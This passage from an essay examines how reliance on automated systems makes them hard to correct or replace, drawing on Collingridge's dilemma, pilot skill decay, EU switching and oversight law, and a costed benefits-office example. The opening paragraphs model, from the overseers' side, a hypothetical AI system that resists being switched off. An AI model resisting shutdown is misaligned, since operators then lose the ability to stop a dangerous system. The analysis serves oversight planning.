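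Dependence would make a system that resisted correction harder to deal with, because it raises the cost of acting on a suspicion. Suppose operators think there is a probability *p* that a system is doing something dangerous. Leaving it on would then cost *L*, and switching it off costs *C* whether or not the suspicion is right. If an attempt to switch it off works with probability *q*, the attempt is worthwhile when

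*p* > *C*/(*qL*).

Let *L* be 100. If people can easily manage without the system, *C* might be 1, and with a reliable off switch (*q* = 1) they should act once their suspicion exceeds 1%. If a hospital or a power grid relies on the system, *C* might be 30, which raises the threshold to 30%. If the system also resists, so that switching it off works only half the time, the threshold rises to 60%. Without the dependence, the same resistance would raise the threshold only from 1% to 2%.

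OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing after an alert makes sense for a training run, but it would be much harder to follow for a system running ambulances.

Operators who have lost the skill to judge a system's work will also take longer to become 60% sure of anything. They may have to ask another AI system, which could have the same fault. This is Wiener's problem, except that the operators' lack of knowledge adds to the delay caused by the machine's speed.

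Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People who hand over a task may still be able to replace the system, revise the arrangement or take the task back, and the loss of control becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to do any of these. Those options would also be the main defence against a system that resisted correction, but people who rely on the system might oppose using them. GPT-4o came back because its users protested, which required no resistance from the model.

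## Measures that keep a system open to change

A system is easiest to replace, or to take a task back from, before many people rely on it. At that stage, though, nobody knows much about what will go wrong. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it complicates attempts to keep a system open to change.

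### Collingridge's dilemma

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. Cars would have been easy to redesign in 1908, but people could not foresee smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later those effects were plain, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it had become slow and expensive.

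Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He considered a decision easy to correct if people could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, suffer little damage in the meantime, and undo the mistake at low cost. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that this advice favours options with low fixed costs and systems made of many small units, even though large units may be cheaper to run.

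Suppose a city expects to need another 1,000 megawatts of electricity. One large power station would cost £2 billion, while ten small ones would cost £250 million each, or £2.5 billion in all. If the forecast is right, choosing small stations costs an extra £500 million. If demand grows by only 300 megawatts, the city can stop after three small stations and spend £750 million, which is £1.25 billion less than the large station would cost. Small stations therefore have the lower expected cost if the chance of such an overestimate is above 500/(500 + 1,250), or about 29%.

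Croy's main objection is that Collingridge's own view leaves people no way to set that percentage. If they can't predict a new technology's effects, as Collingridge said, they can't judge how likely or how serious mistakes are, and so can't decide how much to pay for flexibility. Croy recommends the more modest rule of keeping at least some easily corrected options among those under development. He also thinks foresight is a matter of degree, since people in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars. He seems right. Airlines and hospitals now know the usual ways in which autopilots and records systems fail, so they can roughly estimate the risks, which the first buyers could not.

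### Practice without automation

Aviation regulators have long tried to protect skills that pilots seldom use. According to a report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, they drew on the 1971 research into pilots who had stopped flying. US rules let pilots go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, if they carry no passengers. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thinking. The difference matches the finding that mental skills fade faster than control of the aircraft.

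Those limits don't help pilots who fly every week with the autopilot on. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has therefore added manual exercises to the training it requires of airlines. The exercises include recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings, the two problems that the crew of Air France flight 447 failed to handle. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) also encourages pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival. But it advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number.

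Pilots may pass a familiar exercise without having the skill it is meant to test. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends surprising them, for example by asking for a visual approach from 20 miles out without automatic thrust or steering cues. Surprise exercises might help the pilots Casner and colleagues tested more than their training on a few familiar failures, which had not helped them with puzzling instruments.

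Neither the FAA's advice about ordinary flights nor that of its European counterpart, EASA, is binding. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) is more cautious than the FAA about practising manual flying on commercial flights. It reports that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible. Pilots may also avoid practising even where their airline allows it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of managers at 23 airlines, in which comments mentioned pilots' fear that flight data monitoring would flag any deviation. The survey is small, but the problem is plausible. An airline that wants pilots to practise has to tolerate slightly less precise flying.

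The best evidence that practice helps comes from *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience. However, the researchers compared existing groups of pilots, who may differ in other ways, and did not test a rule requiring practice. It is unclear whether more practice would prevent accidents, or how much is enough. In Park and colleagues' simulation, doing a fifth of tasks unaided preserved less than a third of full skill.

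### The right to leave a supplier

An organisation with skilled staff can still be unable to leave a supplier that holds its records. The EU's Data Act is meant to make leaving cheaper for customers of cloud services, which are computing services run remotely by a supplier. NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026) explains that the switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025, and that public bodies have the same rights as companies. Suppliers must remove obstacles to leaving, and from January 2027 they cannot charge for the move. Customers have to give at most two months' notice. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible.

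Toll-free telephone numbers provide some evidence that rules like this can work. Until 1993, an American business that changed telephone companies lost its toll-free number. Brian Viard found in 2007 that AT&T and MCI reduced their prices when customers could keep their numbers, so even customers who stayed benefited. If Burnat and Davidson's model is correct, customers who can leave more easily will also monitor their suppliers more closely.

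A hospital's records are much harder to move than a telephone number. A company that has built its software around one supplier's database may have to rewrite and retest that software in order to switch, and abolishing transfer fees doesn't cover the cost of that work. The British competition authority reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched providers each year. A rise in the switching rate in Europe after 2027 would be good evidence that the EU's Data Act is working. So far, the evidence mostly concerns prices. TechRound reports that Google dropped some data transfer fees in the EU and UK in response to the Act.

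The EU may also weaken the rules. Under a proposal described in Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, suppliers of custom-made services would be exempt from most switching duties for contracts signed before 12 September 2025. They would still have to phase out switching charges, and the exemption would not cover basic computing infrastructure. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes another change, which would expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early.

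Customers with custom-made software are probably among the most locked in, so the exemption would remove rights from people who especially need them, although renegotiating old contracts does cost money. A draft opinion in the European Parliament (2026) warned that broad exemptions could weaken customers' ability to take their data elsewhere. These changes were not yet law in late October. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks would begin only after the Parliament had agreed on its own position.

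The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives, plan how to transfer the data and the service, and test the plan. The 2026 proposals would change how these firms report cyber incidents, but not their exit duties.

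Plans need testing because they can rest on false assumptions, as the Irish health service's plans did in assuming that its infrastructure would be working. A bank can test on a quiet weekend whether it can restore its records somewhere else, but it can't easily test whether another supplier could take on twenty banks in the same week. The law is too recent for there to be good evidence on how such plans work in a real exit.

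### Oversight that can change a decision

A person who approves whatever a machine recommends has formal authority but little control. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent this by requiring developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, reverse its decisions and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

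Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to software that decides who can have public benefits, which counts as high-risk, but the EU has postponed it. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and policing, which are in the same category as benefits, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The amendment was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The delay leaves time to write technical standards, but it also gives public offices 16 more months to install systems and organise their work around them, which, in Collingridge's account, makes change expensive.

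Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, doubts that rules requiring human oversight work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that they rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests people can't do reliably. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and by providing an official to blame when it fails. Green would instead make an agency show beforehand that the algorithm is appropriate and that people can oversee it in practice. The public would then have to approve its use through a democratic process.

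Article 14 partly addresses Green's criticism by explicitly mentioning over-reliance, but it doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch mistakes. An office could provide the training, the manual and the stop button and still have staff who approve nearly everything. Green's evidence is a good reason to distrust untested human review, but a weaker reason to abolish it, because a claimant in unusual circumstances may need someone who can depart from the standard answer.

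Airports test their baggage screeners with X-ray machines that insert fake images of weapons among the real bags and record how many the screeners notice. A benefits office could test its reviewers the same way, by mixing 50 deliberately wrong decisions into a month's reviews and stopping them from reaching claimants. If reviewers caught only ten, the office would know that about four in five errors of that kind were getting through.

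### Rules that bind competitors

A company that pays for practice, exit plans and careful reviewers has costs that its competitors may avoid. Collingridge also saw competition as an obstacle to control because, as Genus and Stirling explain, rivals may concentrate on improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

In the example of the two insurers, if only one kept its reviewers, it would lose business to its rival, and the customers it lost would go without review anyway. A fine of more than 3, the amount each gained by dropping review, would remove the temptation for both, and they might even welcome the rule. If inspectors caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be more than 6.

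Road haulage shows how well such a rule can work. American law limits how long truck drivers may drive, and a company that ignores the limit can deliver sooner than one that obeys it. In December 2017 the government began requiring most trucks to carry a device that records driving time. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that drivers then broke the limits less often. But crashes did not fall, and drivers for small companies committed more offences such as speeding. The rule changed the behaviour that inspectors could measure, but competition still rewarded fast delivery. A law requiring human review could fail similarly if companies told reviewers to spend ten seconds on each case.

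A common rule also conflicts with Collingridge's advice to keep several options open. If every company has to work the same way, a mistake in the rule affects all of them, and no company is trying an alternative. A rule about results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch, at least lets companies use different methods.

### A benefits office that loses its software

An invented office that receives 2,000 claims a week shows what some of these measures might cost. Software decides 1,800 of the claims (90%), and trained caseworkers decide the other 200. Each manual decision takes an hour and a half, so a caseworker with 30 hours a week for claims can decide 20, and the office needs ten caseworkers. Each caseworker costs €60,000 a year, including cover for leave.

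The software then stops for two weeks. In that time 4,000 claims arrive and the caseworkers decide 400, leaving 3,600 waiting. If the office had kept handling 20% of its claims manually, it would have had 20 caseworkers, who would have decided 800 and left 3,200 waiting.

A cheaper option is to keep manual work at 10% and create a reserve of 40 employees from other departments who decide claims one day a month. At about €270 per person per day, this costs roughly €130,000 a year. During the stoppage, they leave their usual jobs and work half as fast as regular caseworkers.

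| | Claims decided in two weeks | Backlog | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% manual | 400 | 3,600 | None |
| 20% manual | 800 | 3,200 | €600,000 |
| 10% manual with a reserve of 40 | 1,200 | 2,800 | About €130,000 |

Doubling the manual share reduces the backlog by only 11%. If the software fails for two weeks once every five years, the office spends €3 million to decide 400 more claims on time, or €7,500 per additional claim. The reserve reduces the backlog more and costs less, although its members' usual work has to wait.

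The urgency of the claims in a backlog matters as well as their number, because some claimants need money sooner than others. Suppose 15% of claims, or 600 in two weeks, are urgent. Ten caseworkers working only on urgent claims would leave 200 of them undecided. Twenty caseworkers could decide all 600 and still have time for 200 other claims. Putting urgent claims first only works if the office can identify them without the software.

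Extra caseworkers also become more useful if the software is never restored, for example because a court rules it unlawful. The office would then need 100 caseworkers. Suppose each trained caseworker can teach two newcomers at a time, training takes 12 weeks, and teaching doesn't slow the teachers down. If the office started with ten caseworkers, it would have 30 after 12 weeks, 90 after 24 and enough after 36, and its backlog would reach 40,800 claims. If it started with 20, it would have enough after 24 weeks, and its backlog would reach 28,800 claims, which is 29% smaller.

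Manual work can also reveal that software should be stopped. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and demanded repayment from people who often owed nothing. The government unlawfully collected about A$750 million from some 380,000 people, who would have been better off if the software had been stopped. A welfare office could have caseworkers decide 200 randomly chosen claims a week without seeing the software's answer. If the software was wrongly refusing 3% of claims, the sample would include about six wrong refusals a week. The office would have to investigate each disagreement, since caseworkers make mistakes too.

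### When dependence is worth accepting

Deciding every claim by hand would cost the office €6 million a year in caseworkers, compared with €600,000 now. The difference would probably pay for the software and still cover the reserve many times over. Manual work would also be slower. Suppose a manual decision took three weeks because of queues, while the software decides within a day. The 1,800 claims that the software handles each week would then wait a total of 5,400 weeks. In the two-week stoppage, the 3,600 delayed claims wait about one week each on average, or about 3,600 weeks in total, assuming that the software clears them as soon as it returns. An ordinary week of manual work would therefore cause more waiting than the whole stoppage.

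The same reasoning applies where mistakes can kill. EASA says automation has contributed substantially to the improvement in flight safety. An airline that gave up autopilots to keep its pilots in practice might well have more accidents, so it makes sense for pilots to depend on the autopilot most of the time and sometimes practise flying without it.

Dependence is harder to justify when damage grows quickly during a failure, when everyone who could help has lost the same system, or when nobody can tell that the system is wrong. A supplier can also ask for a higher price if it knows the office would need 36 weeks to manage without its software.

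These costs and benefits change after the office buys the software, so managers can't weigh them just once. They could switch the software off for one planned day a year and count how many claims the caseworkers decide. If ten caseworkers decide the expected 40 claims one year but only 25 of similar difficulty three years later, the office is becoming more dependent on the software, and managers have learned this while the software still works.
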